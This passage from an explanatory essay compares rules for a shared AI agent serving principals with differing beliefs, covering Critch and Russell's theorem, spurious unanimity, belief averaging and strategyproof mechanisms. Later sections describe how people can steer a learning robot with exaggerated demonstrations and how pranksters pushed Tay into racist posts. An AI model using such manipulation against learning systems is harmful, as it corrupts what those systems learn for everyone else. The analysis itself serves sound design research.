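Small differences in the principals' predictions also add up as the agent keeps observing. Suppose Alice thinks that each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks 40%, and both treat the cakes as independent. Every red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and every green one divides it by 1.5. After 100 cakes, 60 of them red, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and Bob has almost no influence on what the agent does. A principal who is certain of something can lose all weight at once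 if it proves false. This happened in a simulation by Desai and colleagues, where one principal believed that ice could never make a robot slip, and the robot slipped.

Nobody expects this to happen to them. In the original example, before the robot sees the cake, Alice expects her share of the weight afterwards to be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and Bob expects the same for his own share. Both therefore expect to gain influence, even though their shares will add up to 100%.

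### The starting weights

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. If Alice and Bob are 90% sure of opposite colours, these are the Pareto-optimal policies, apart from lotteries between neighbouring rows:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | To Bob | To Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | Split | To Bob | 18 | 29 |
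| 18% to 82% | To Alice | To Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | To Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | To Alice | To Alice | 30 | 0 |

Splitting the cake regardless of its colour isn't in the table because it isn't Pareto-optimal at any weight. The full bet is best for any starting weight between 18% and 82%, so Alice and Bob could disagree sharply about who deserves more and still choose the same policy.

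Bargaining gets harder if one side has a good alternative. The first limitation Critch lists for the theorem is that it ignores what each side could get without a deal. Suppose that Bob has another offer worth 28 to him and Alice has none. He'd turn down the full bet, which he expects to be worth only 27. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help choose among the policies that remain, but bargaining theory offers several rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes three of them as ways to pick a point on the Pareto frontier. One is Nash's rule, from the previous section. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the best gain available to it. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller gain.

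In this case, Nash's rule selects the second row of the table, which gives Alice 18 and Bob 29. If we count only deals that both would accept, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them about 13.8 and 29.2. The egalitarian rule gives them about 1.9 and 29.9. Bob can't gain more than 2 from any deal, and the egalitarian rule limits Alice to roughly the same gain. The choice of rule therefore affects Alice far more than Bob.

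The last two results are lotteries between the first two rows. Starting weights alone can't single out either lottery, because at the weight where the first two rows tie, every lottery between them has the same weighted sum. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly, so that the frontier is curved and each point on it has its own weights.

### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the principals have common knowledge of one another's priors and of the policy, and still disagree after discussion. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

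The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior can't disagree once they have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Filan raised this as an objection to the idea that reasonable people can go on disagreeing. Critch replied that real people don't start from the same prior, since they differ in genes, culture and education. This difference in priors is enough to make the theorem consistent with Aumann's.

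Critch also doubted that people often have common knowledge of their disagreements. Two people may argue about whether AI systems should respect privacy, narrow it down to whether people without privacy will be distressed, and never notice that they mean different things by "distressed". In Critch's experience, longer discussion of a lasting disagreement always turns up some confusion or a difference in information. This is a good reason not to rely on Aumann's theorem in practice, but it also counts against Critch's own theorem, which assumes that the principals know exactly where they differ. If they don't, some of the bets that a shifting-weight agent settles would really be misunderstandings.

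People may also have private information. If Alice knows that Bob has already glimpsed the cake, she should treat his confidence as evidence rather than as an opportunity to bet. Critch suggests she might give up some of her starting weight in return for what he knows. One way to settle on beliefs would be to ask each of them how their probabilities would depend on the other's, then look for a pair of probabilities consistent with both answers. But there may be several such pairs, and it isn't clear how to choose between them.

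The remaining assumptions are that the agent remembers all its observations and actions, that it can choose at random between policies before it starts, and that the principals do nothing more after choosing a policy. They can't switch the agent off, renegotiate or influence what it observes. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually remain part of the agent's environment, and they leave that case to future work. This is the normal situation for a shared office assistant, since Ana and Ben will both be at work the next day and either could book another train.

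The principals are also ideal Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something new. Critch told Filan that this was a major shortcoming, since people often change their minds just by thinking. They could change their minds about fairness as well as facts. Someone who imagines being in another person's position may see that an arrangement is unfair without learning anything new about the world.

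### The case for sharing a system

The argument for the rule is that it makes people more willing to share an agent. Critch and Russell give the examples of an office assistant that a team controls, household robots that a family owns, and a security system that several companies or countries run together. In each case, people could have separate systems instead, so a shared one has to be attractive enough to compete. A policy that takes their different beliefs into account looks better to everyone at the time they decide whether to share.

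In the interview with Filan, Critch put the argument in terms of probability. Each side will walk away if the plan is worth less to it than its best alternative, and neither side knows exactly how good the other's alternative is. Any improvement that leaves neither side worse off makes it less likely that someone will walk away needlessly. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's alternatives are independent of each other and equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 30. The probability that both accept is (20/30)², or 44%, for an even split and (27/30)², or 81%, for the bet.

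The stakes are much higher when countries are deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and the race could leave all of them with less time to make their systems safe. Critch and Russell write that preventing such races was Critch's main motivation for the work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked at the time, added an argument when it announced the theorem. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2017), developers already have strong reasons to cooperate if AI is hard to align with anyone's values, because whose values a superintelligent system serves would matter far less than whether it serves anyone's. But developers disagree about how hard alignment is, so some may see a race as less dangerous than others do. This is a disagreement about facts, and MIRI hoped that formal methods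 for handling such disagreements could produce policies that every side prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing.

The theorem supports part of this case by showing that taking account of principals' different beliefs can make a shared policy look better to each of them. The cake example shows that the gain can be large. None of the three papers tests whether companies or governments would share systems more often as a result. Principals who want different things but agree about the facts gain nothing by using the shifting-weight rule instead of Harsanyi's.

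Critch and Russell also see a use for the theorem in ordinary contracts. When people with different beliefs negotiate a contract and try to secure every possible mutual gain, the result will tend to include hidden bets. Stating those bets openly might help them find terms that both sides like better, and would let them see what they could lose.

Critch has since said that he doesn't recommend the rule as it stands. He told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto-optimality requires, is partly a negative result, and shows a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. He used the podcast itself as an example. Suppose a guest trusts the recording software, while the host knows that it doesn't respect anyone's privacy. The guest agrees to take part and is later harmed by the mistake, but might have refused if better informed. A long-running AI system would settle bets like this at every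 step, and someone with poor information could lose nearly all their influence.

Filan replied that people already accept institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch answered that not everyone does, and that the Occupy Wall Street protests were partly a response to a system in which those who predict best accumulate more and more. The comparison also makes the shifting-weight rule look milder than it is. As Filan pointed out, investors who know little can buy a fund that tracks the whole market, but the theorem includes no such protection for a badly informed principal.

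Critch thought that if his work did any harm, it would most likely be because someone implemented the formula directly. People would agree to the policy because it looked excellent by their own beliefs, and some of them would turn out to be badly wrong. He hoped that researchers would instead design ways for the people who control an AI system to share information first, so that they start on a more equal footing.

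Sharing information could stop Alice and Bob from both wanting the bet. If they agreed on any probability for red, their expected utilities from the bet would add up to 30, so they couldn't both prefer it to splitting the cake, which gives them 20 each. They both prefer the bet only because they hold contradictory beliefs, which is why critics of the rule call such unanimity spurious.

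## Third view: agreement based on contradictory beliefs should not bind the agent

On the third view, the robot doesn't have to bet on the cake's colour just because Alice and Bob both want it to. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) makes the main argument for this view. Mongin wrote it in 1997, two years after proving that an agent with a single set of beliefs can't respect every agreement between people with different beliefs. The best-known remedy gives the agent an average of their beliefs and fixed weights on their interests. The robot then splits the cake, although Alice and Bob would both rather bet.

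### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Mongin's theorem concerns a group of people, and an agent that chooses for them, who each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities and utility function. The agent must also respect unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two plans, the agent is too, and if someone prefers one plan and nobody prefers the other, the agent prefers it as well. Harsanyi showed that such an agent is possible when everyone has the same probabilities. Mongin proved that it is impossible when people differ in both probabilities and utilities, apart from some special cases.

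The cake example shows why. Suppose the robot can also throw the cake away, and compare two plans that leave Alice with nothing. The first gives Bob the cake only if it is green, and the second only if it is red. Alice is indifferent, but Bob prefers the first plan because his expected utility is 27 under it and 3 under the second. The robot must therefore prefer the first plan too, so it must consider green more likely than red. But if the plans instead give the cake to Alice and leave Bob with nothing, the same reasoning requires the robot to consider red more likely.

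A weaker version of unanimity binds the agent only when everyone strictly prefers the same plan. An agent can satisfy this version only by adopting one person's probabilities or utilities. Relaxing the requirement that the agent maximise expected utility does not help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that the conflict persists for many kinds of group preference that are more flexible.

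The shifting-weight rule avoids the contradiction because it uses Alice's probabilities to evaluate her prospects and Bob's to evaluate his. In effect, giving Alice the whole cake counts for more when the cake is red. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that a group can fully respect unanimity if the value it assigns to an outcome can depend on the state of the world.

A designer therefore has to give up either the agent's single set of beliefs and values or full respect for unanimity. Mongin reports that most writers would give up unanimity, because they regard coherent beliefs as a requirement of rationality. He thinks this reasoning is incomplete without a separate argument that a group must be rational in the same way as a person. His essay instead criticises unanimity directly.

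### The duel and spurious unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either can back down. For each of them, winning is worth 1, no duel 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. A man who puts his chance of winning at p values the duel at p − 5(1 − p), so he'll fight only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both men are at least 85% sure of winning. They can't both be right, and if they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would go home. Gilboa and colleagues claim that the men's agreement doesn't give society a reason to approve the duel, but they don't claim that it shouldn't take place.

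Mongin called this spurious unanimity, in which people agree because their differences in belief cancel out their differences in utility. In a political example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view.

Such cases are common. Mongin showed that in the standard theory of subjective probability, if two people disagree at all about probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many choices.

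He starts from the idea that anyone who chooses for a group needs a reason for the choice. The group's preference alone isn't enough, because people may not have considered the consequences of what they prefer, so the reason must come from their own reasons for preferring it. Alice wants the bet because she thinks the cake will probably be red, and Bob wants it because he thinks the cake will probably be green. The unanimity principle gives the robot no way to decide between these reasons. Their agreement is therefore not a reason for or against the bet, and the robot needs some other basis for its decision.

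Mongin applied the argument even to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that a new bridge will end a poor country's traditional way of life and make its poorest people more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and another wants only the second, but each would accept the other effect to get the one it wants. Mongin denied that their agreement justifies building the bridge. This goes too far for a shared agent, because many ordinary compromises work this way and don't require anyone to be mistaken.

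In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) limit the objection to differences in belief. They compare a trade with a bet. In the trade, two people who each have an apple and a banana swap so that one ends up with both apples and the other with both bananas. In the bet, two people stake a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two thirds and the other thinks one third. The two exchanges are mathematically identical, but at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, which can't be true of a taste for fruit.

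An agent that observes only choices may be unable to tell these cases apart. If Alice thought the two colours equally likely but enjoyed red cake nine times as much as green, she would make the same choices as she does now. Giving her the red cakes would then satisfy a taste, just as the fruit swap does. Dietrich mentions, as a general difficulty for the third view, that choices reveal people's beliefs only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to them in every state of the world. The agent would have to find out why people want something as well as what they want.

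### Averaging beliefs and adding utilities

The 2004 paper by Gilboa and colleagues keeps unanimity for choices where beliefs don't conflict. Their restricted condition applies only to options whose possible outcomes have probabilities on which everyone agrees, such as the result of a fair coin toss. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the agent must be too. They proved that the agent meets this condition exactly when its probabilities and its utilities are both weighted sums of the people's own:

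P₀ = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ and U₀ = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

The belief weights, v₁ and v₂, add up to 1 and can differ from the weights on interests, w₁ and w₂. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. With positive weights, the result is the belief-averaging rule. The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) combines belief averaging with rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

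The first step of the proof shows how a condition on preferences can determine beliefs. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of 50%. They will then be indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't happen. Under the condition, the agent must also be indifferent, so its own probability for the event must be 50%. Gilboa and colleagues then show that the agent's probability for every event is a linear function of the people's probabilities.

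With equal weights, the robot gives red a probability of 50%, but this forecast doesn't affect how it divides the cake. It splits the cake whatever the colour, as a robot with equal fixed weights would.

The forecast does matter to Ana and Ben. Averaging their estimates of 60% and 20% gives a 40% chance of a strike, which rises to about 86% if a notice appears. The evening train then scores 5.5 and the morning train about 3.1, so the assistant books the evening train. If there is no notice, it books the morning train. Here the belief-averaging rule with equal weights gives the same policy as the shifting-weight rule.

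The two rules use evidence differently, however. Under the shifting-weight rule, a good prediction increases both the influence of a person's beliefs and the weight on their interests. Belief averaging separates the two. Bayes' rule treats the two priors as competing hypotheses and multiplies each belief weight by its likelihood. After a history h, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

v₁L₁E₁[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | h, a] + v₂L₂E₂[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | h, a]

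The likelihoods L₁ and L₂ change only how much the agent relies on each person's beliefs. The agent uses both sets of beliefs to judge what is good for each person, and w₁ and w₂ stay fixed. Once the notice appears, the weight on Ana's beliefs rises from 50% to 69%, but her interests still count for half. Under the shifting-weight rule, her interests would also count for 69%.

The difference grows over time. Alice, who gave each cake a 60% chance of being red, predicted the series of 100 cakes better than Bob, who gave each a 40% chance. After the series, a belief-averaging robot that started with equal weights would rely almost entirely on Alice's beliefs to predict the next cake's colour, but it would still give Bob half of every cake.

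The agent has to average the beliefs once, at the start, and then update the result. As Pivato and Tchouante point out, averaging people's updated beliefs generally gives a different answer. Dietrich shows this with a new version of the duel, in which the winner depends on which of three things is true:

| | First man is stronger and wins | Second man is stronger and wins | Second man has a better weapon and wins |
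|---|---|---|---|
| First man's prior | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's prior | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The men then learn that neither has a better weapon. Updating the average of their beliefs gives the first man an 83% chance of winning. If each man updates separately, they put his chance at 94% and 50%, which average 72%. In this version the second man doesn't mind dying, so the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The group therefore favours the duel only if the first man's chance is above 80%, which it is when the average is updated but not when the updates are averaged. The results differ because the first man had given the news a probability of 90% and the second only 30%, so updating the average gives the first man's beliefs three quarters of the weight.

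Dietrich wants a method that gives the same answer in either order. Under mild conditions, geometric averaging is the only such method. For each possible state of the world, the agent raises each person's probability to a power equal to that person's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. The agent still combines people's interests as a weighted sum.

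Geometric averaging also has a drawback, which is that accurate predictions never increase anyone's weight. In the series of cakes, Alice's and Bob's opposite leanings cancel out exactly when weighted equally, so a robot using the geometric average would still put the chance of another red cake at 50% after 100 red cakes in a row. If it updated the ordinary average instead, it would soon adopt Alice's figure.

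### A belief that could justify the choice to everyone

Averaging gives the agent a complete ranking of policies. The No-Betting-Pareto criterion, which Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2014, only tests whether one option is an acceptable improvement on another. Everyone affected must prefer the new option by their own beliefs. There must also be at least one set of probabilities that would lead all of them to prefer it if they shared those probabilities, even if nobody actually holds them.

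Their example of a good deal is a start-up that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. The founder thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. An investor thinks it is 30% likely but doesn't mind risk, and agrees to put up the $1 million for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement. Its purpose is to share a risk. The oil bet fails the test because no single probability makes both sides expect a gain.

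The cake bet also fails, because no single probability of red would make it at least as good as splitting for both Alice and Bob. The probability would have to be at least 2/3 for Alice and at most 1/3 for Bob. Gilboa and colleagues proved that any pure bet between people who don't enjoy risk fails for the same reason.

The train policy passes this test. Ana and Ben both prefer waiting for the notice to booking the evening train straight away. Ana's estimate of the chance of a strike is three times Ben's, but they would both still prefer waiting if they shared any estimate below about 69%. Their agreement therefore does not depend on the difference between their estimates.

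An advantage of the test is that a regulator can apply it without measuring beliefs, knowing only the parties' utilities and that they agreed to the deal. But the result can depend on far-fetched possibilities. Gilboa and colleagues describe a joint investment that returns 3 to one partner in the first state of the world, 3 to the other in the second, and 4 to each in a third. Each partner is certain of the state that pays them 3. The investment passes the test because a shared belief in the third state would justify it, although both partners consider that state impossible.

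Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that people who contradict each other may also be wrong about what they agree on. But they admit that someone could make a bad deal pass the test by adding a state in which the deal brings everyone eternal bliss. Anyone applying the test to an AI agent would therefore need to choose the list of possible states carefully.

The test also doesn't determine what the robot should do with the cake. The bet isn't an acceptable improvement on splitting, but splitting isn't an improvement on the bet either, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. If the robot's default were to bet, the test would give it no reason to switch to splitting.

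### Efficiency under every mixture of beliefs

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a test that does rule out the bet. They introduce it with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it was natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that it wasn't. They bet $100. To settle the bet they had to cut the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 for a new one. Each expected to gain $80 from the bet and spend $45 on the pillow, for a net gain of $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

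Their criterion uses every mixture of the people's beliefs. For Stiglitz and Wilson, these mixtures cover every probability from 10% to 90% that the pillow contains down. A plan is belief-neutral inefficient if, under each of these probabilities, some other plan would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The better plan can differ from one probability to the next. At 90%, for example, Wilson could pay Stiglitz $80 instead of betting. Wilson's expected loss would fall from $85 to $80, Stiglitz's expected gain would rise from $35 to $80, and the pillow would stay intact.

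The cake bet is inefficient in the same way. If red has a shared probability of q, the bet gives Alice 30q and Bob 30(1 − q). For every q strictly between 0 and 1, another policy does better:

| Shared probability of red | Bet: Alice, Bob | A better policy | Better policy: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27, 3 | 70% chance that Alice gets it all, otherwise split | 27, 6 |
| 70% | 21, 9 | 10% chance that Alice gets it all, otherwise split | 21, 18 |
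| 50% | 15, 15 | Always split | 20, 20 |
| 10% | 3, 27 | 70% chance that Bob gets it all, otherwise split | 6, 27 |

Always splitting the cake and always giving Bob the whole cake are both efficient under every mixture, so the criterion doesn't determine how to share the cake.

The waste here comes from the risk of getting nothing, which Alice and Bob dislike, rather than from destroying a pillow. If half a cake were worth 15 to each of them, half as much as a whole one, the bet would waste nothing and would be efficient under the criterion. It would still fail the No-Betting-Pareto test as an improvement on splitting. The result would also change if Alice were certain of red and Bob of green, because the mixtures would then include 100% and 0%. At those two probabilities the bet gives one person the whole cake, which is efficient, so the criterion would no longer classify the bet as efficient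 or inefficient.

Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion leaves some plans unclassified. In one version of the pillow story, Wilson believes that the pillow is probably poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow would bring a benefit of $100. The bet then produces a total gain according to Wilson's beliefs and a total loss according to Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise governments not to intervene in the market in such cases. A robot holding a cake doesn't have that option, because it has to do something with the cake.

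The criterion also assumes that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside disagreements that come from different priors, but those are the disagreements in Critch and Russell's theorem, whose principals make no mistakes in their reasoning. The 2014 argument from Gilboa and colleagues is more relevant here. They assume that everyone is fully rational by the usual standards, and object only that contradictory beliefs can't all be right.

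### The price and the second view's reply

An agent that follows the third view gives up ex ante Pareto-optimality. By their own estimates, Alice and Bob each lose about a quarter of what they expected from the bet. Mongin's theorem shows that any agent that has one set of beliefs and cares about both people's interests will sometimes have to impose such a loss.

A defender of the second view can reply that the robot works for Alice and Bob and should respect their judgement. If it refused the bet, it would override a choice that both of them made knowingly, without knowing which of them is wrong. Brunnermeier and colleagues concede that their criterion is paternalistic, but point out that it applies only to conflicts between people, not to one person's foolish decisions. Critch also makes the practical argument that people are more likely to share an agent if its policy looks good to them.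 The robot may not even be able to prevent the bet. If it gives them half the cake each, Alice and Bob can still agree, before they see the cake, that whoever guesses the colour wrong must hand over their half.

Gilboa and colleagues (2014) consider the argument that people have the same right to act on their beliefs as on their tastes. They don't accept it, but they understand its appeal when people risk their own money. They find it much less convincing for institutions that manage other people's money. A pension fund couldn't excuse earning half the market return by saying it had adopted very optimistic beliefs on its members' behalf.

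Two colleagues who share an agent have a good claim to have it carry out their bet if they have discussed the odds and will bear the losses themselves. Companies and governments have a weaker claim, because most of the people who would lose from a mistaken forecast never agreed to the bet.

On the second view, the agent should judge what is good for a principal using that principal's own probabilities, because they are part of the principal's standpoint. On the third, the agent should treat those probabilities as evidence about the world and combine them with everyone else's. The third view is more convincing when one side is badly informed, as in Critch's podcast example, and the second is more convincing when people have shared all they know and still disagree.

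### When shared beliefs mislead

Agreement can mislead even when people's beliefs match. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies people who consider a range of probabilities plausible. Such a person calls one option at least as good as another only if that holds under every probability in the range. Otherwise they may reserve judgement. It seems natural to require that if nobody calls an option at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either.

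Kurata and Nakamura show that this rule can fail. Two politicians compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other, the values are reversed. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the first state. For each of them, the reform's expected value then ranges from −50 to 10, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Yet the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so with equal weights the status quo is better whatever the probability. Each politician hesitates because of a different probability within the same range. Kurata and Nakamura proved that a group that always follows the rule must ignore someone's interests, unless everyone holds the same single prior.

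The proposed repair respects shared hesitation only where people want the same outcomes. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it needs a 70% chance of the first state to be worthwhile. One politician considers 60% to 80% plausible and the other 20% to 30%. Neither would endorse the reform, but an earlier rule would have let the group adopt a figure of 80% and go ahead. Under the new rule, the group must keep its own range of probabilities, which has to include some weighted average of every pair of plausible probabilities, one from each person. Because 60% and 20% are one such pair, the range must include a figure no higher than 60%, so the group can't endorse the reform either.

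People may also agree on a probability only because each lacks the other's information. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains mostly black balls and, say, 10% white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, then both drew white balls, and the number is certainly even.

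The belief-averaging rule would give 10%, because any average of 10% and 10% is 10%. The restricted condition from 2004 does not prevent this, since it applies precisely when people agree on a probability. Geometric averaging gives the right answer here because each person has ruled out every possibility in which their own ball was black, leaving only "both white". But this method also lets anyone rule out a possibility by being wrongly certain that it is false.

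The simplest solution is for the two people to tell each other what they think. Once each hears the other say 10%, both realise that there were two white balls. As *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* notes, the problem disappears if people can exchange their information and have a common interest in doing so. Critch and Russell's assumption that the principals have already taken their disagreement into account is meant to cover such exchanges. The assumption would not hold if an assistant collected each person's estimate separately and averaged them.

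Pivato and Tchouante conclude that no single theorem should determine both the agent's beliefs and its weights. The agent's beliefs should depend on evidence, while its weights reflect an ethical judgment about whose interests should count. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from a condition that does not restrict the group's beliefs. A designer who followed them could fix the weights on Ana's and Ben's interests and get the probability of a strike from whatever source predicts strikes best. If that source is Ana, the assistant depends on her to report her estimate honestly, even though a higher estimate would make the assistant more likely to book the train she wants.

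## Whether people will tell the agent what they want and believe

Suppose the assistant must book Ana and Ben's train immediately, before the union could post a notice, and averages their beliefs with equal weights. Ana's 60% and Ben's 20% average to a 40% chance of a strike, at which the morning train has the higher total utility, 13.6 against 11. But Ana prefers the evening train, which by her own estimate is worth 8 to her, while the morning train is worth only 4. The evening train has the higher total when the chance of a strike is above about 56%. If Ana reports 95%, the average rises to 57.5%, and the assistant books the evening train. Ben could prevent this by reporting 0%, but the assistant would then be averaging two false reports.

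People may also find it worthwhile to mislead an agent about their utilities, whether it asks them or watches what they do.

### Gibbard's theorems

Ideally, a designer would use a straightforward mechanism, in which each person has one best way to act whatever the others do, so nobody gains by guessing how the others will act. Machine learning papers usually call a mechanism strategyproof if the best way to act is to be honest.

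In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a procedure that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible outcomes is straightforward only if one person dictates the outcome. A small election shows why ordinary voting isn't straightforward. Three people vote on options A, B and C, and lots decide any tie. One voter likes A best and B second. If the others vote for B and C, voting for A only produces a three-way tie, so she may do better to vote for B and elect it. If the others vote for A and C, she should vote for A. With just two options, she should always vote for the one she prefers, since a vote for the other could only hurt her.

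Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to procedures that use chance. Under a technical condition, a straightforward procedure must be a lottery over simpler procedures, each of which either lets one person choose from a fixed menu or limits the outcome to two options. One example is drawing a person at random and doing as they say. Nobody has a reason to lie, because their answer matters only if they are drawn. But in the earlier three-option example, this procedure would never choose the compromise, because it is nobody's favourite.

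The theorems cover any procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues applied them to multi-principal apprenticeship learning, in which several humans each demonstrate how they would carry out a task. The robot infers what they want from the demonstrations, then acts to maximise their combined reward. Each demonstration works like a ballot, and the robot's behaviour is the election result. So unless the robot obeys one person or considers only two courses of action, some people will sometimes do better by giving a misleading demonstration. This assumes that people care little about the demonstration itself compared with what the robot does afterwards.

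### Misleading a robot that learns by watching

A widely used learning method assumes that people plan well but make random errors, and looks for the reward function that makes their demonstrations most likely. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time spent in each part of a house. If φᵢ stands for the features of person i's demonstration, the method ends up with a robot whose behaviour matches the average:

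expected features of the robot's behaviour = (φ₁ + … + φ_N) / N

In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues pointed out that a strategic person can steer a robot that matches the average of the features N people demonstrate. To get the robot to behave with features φ*, she should demonstrate Nφ* minus the sum of everyone else's features, or come as close to that as she can.

Suppose a household robot learns how to divide an hour between watering the garden and sweeping the floor by averaging two people's demonstrations. One person wants it to spend 60% of the time watering, and the other wants 20%. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot waters for 40% of the hour. But if the first person waters for the whole hour, the average rises to 60%, exactly what she wants. The second person can respond by sweeping for the whole hour, which brings the average down to 50%. Both demonstrations are then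 more extreme than what the two people want. In a larger group, each person has less influence. If nine other people each water for 20% of the hour, her exaggeration moves the average only from 24% to 28%.

In Fickinger and colleagues' multi-principal assistance game, a computer can quickly work out the best lie, because they turned the problem into a form of least-squares fitting. The game therefore lacks the protection some voting researchers have hoped for, that finding the best lie would take a computer too long to be practical.

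One experiment tested this on a simulated grid of five by six squares with three features, where each demonstration lasts 40 steps. The second of two humans gives the first feature a weight of 0.9, the second a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 0. When the first human cares only about the first feature, the second human does best by behaving honestly. When the first human cares only about the third feature, the best demonstration the program found for the second human differs from what she would do for herself. The experiment has only two simulated people, and the strategic one knows exactly what the other will demonstrate. It shows that lying can benefit a person and that overlapping interests can remove the reason to lie, but it doesn't measure how often real people would lie.

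Fickinger and colleagues see a similar problem in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users. Pranksters got it to post racist comments in less than 24 hours, partly by sending it very extreme messages. The parallel is loose because the pranksters wanted entertainment rather than a better compromise, but in both cases extreme input had more effect than moderate input.

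### Why honest favourites are not enough

An agent can also fail when everyone is honest. In their July paper, Fickinger and colleagues describe a second game, based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing repeatedly among options with different payoffs. At each step the robot either chooses an option itself or lets one of the humans choose. The robot sees what people choose but not how much they enjoy it. Its regret is the total welfare lost so far by not using the best option for the group.

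A robot that watches and then copies one human who always picks her favourite has no regret. With several humans, its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps for some preferences. In the three-option example, a robot that commits to either person's favourite loses 0.2 per step, or 200 after 1,000 steps. Watching for longer doesn't help, because neither person ever picks B, the compromise.

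People who make mistakes would reveal more. In the usual model of noisy choice, someone mistakenly picks an option more often if it is nearly as good as their favourite. The first person would pick B by mistake more often than C, so the robot could learn from the difference.

### Demonstrations that have consequences

Fickinger and colleagues propose that robots learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. In their December paper, they call a mechanism of this kind collegial. Each person then maximises

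β × (payoff from their own demonstration) + (payoff from the robot's behaviour)

where β says how much the demonstration counts compared with what the robot does. Lying now has a price, because a person who wants to mislead the robot has to do something she doesn't like.

Suppose a task has one step, payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and β is 11. Anyone who picks something other than their favourite loses at least 1 point, which β multiplies to at least 11. The lie can gain them at most 10, if it makes the robot switch from their worst option to their best. Honesty is therefore always better, however the robot uses the demonstrations. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that casting a ballot doesn't itself lower the voter's payoff.

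Fickinger and colleagues state that the result holds for tasks of any length if β is above M, the highest payoff in a single step, but their argument doesn't establish this for tasks with more than one step. Over T steps, a lie can still lose the human as little as β, if it worsens only one step by one point, but it can change the robot's behaviour in every step and so gain up to T × M. The safe bound is therefore T × M. In a task of 40 steps with payoffs of up to 10 per step, β would have to be above 400. This is a worst case, and a smaller β may be enough in practice. In the grid world, the second human became honest once β was above 100, and the total welfare from the robot's behaviour then rose considerably.

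How much people lose by lying also depends on how strongly they prefer their favourite option. If someone's two best options are worth 10 and 9.9, they lose only 0.1 each time they pick the second, so β has to be above 100 to deter lying even in a one-step task. When the values of people's two best options can be arbitrarily close, no fixed β is enough to deter everyone from lying.

In the bandit game, people can make their demonstrations count for more by repeating them. Suppose each person's favourite option is worth 1 to them and every other option is worth at most 0.9. The robot watches each person for a number of turns, treats their most frequent choice as their vote, and then carries out the winning option once. To cast a false vote, a person has to choose something other than their favourite on at least half of their turns. With more than 20 turns each, they lose more than 1 in total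 by doing this, which no single action by the robot can make up for. Nobody therefore has a reason to manipulate the vote, even when there are many options.

But this works only because the robot acts once. If it repeated the winning option 1,000 times, each person would need more than 20,000 turns. People usually want an assistant because it will do far more than they do. In the office-supplies game, the human makes 2 items and the robot makes 90 or more. The remedy is better suited to a robot that learns from work people would be doing anyway than to one that learns from a brief lesson.

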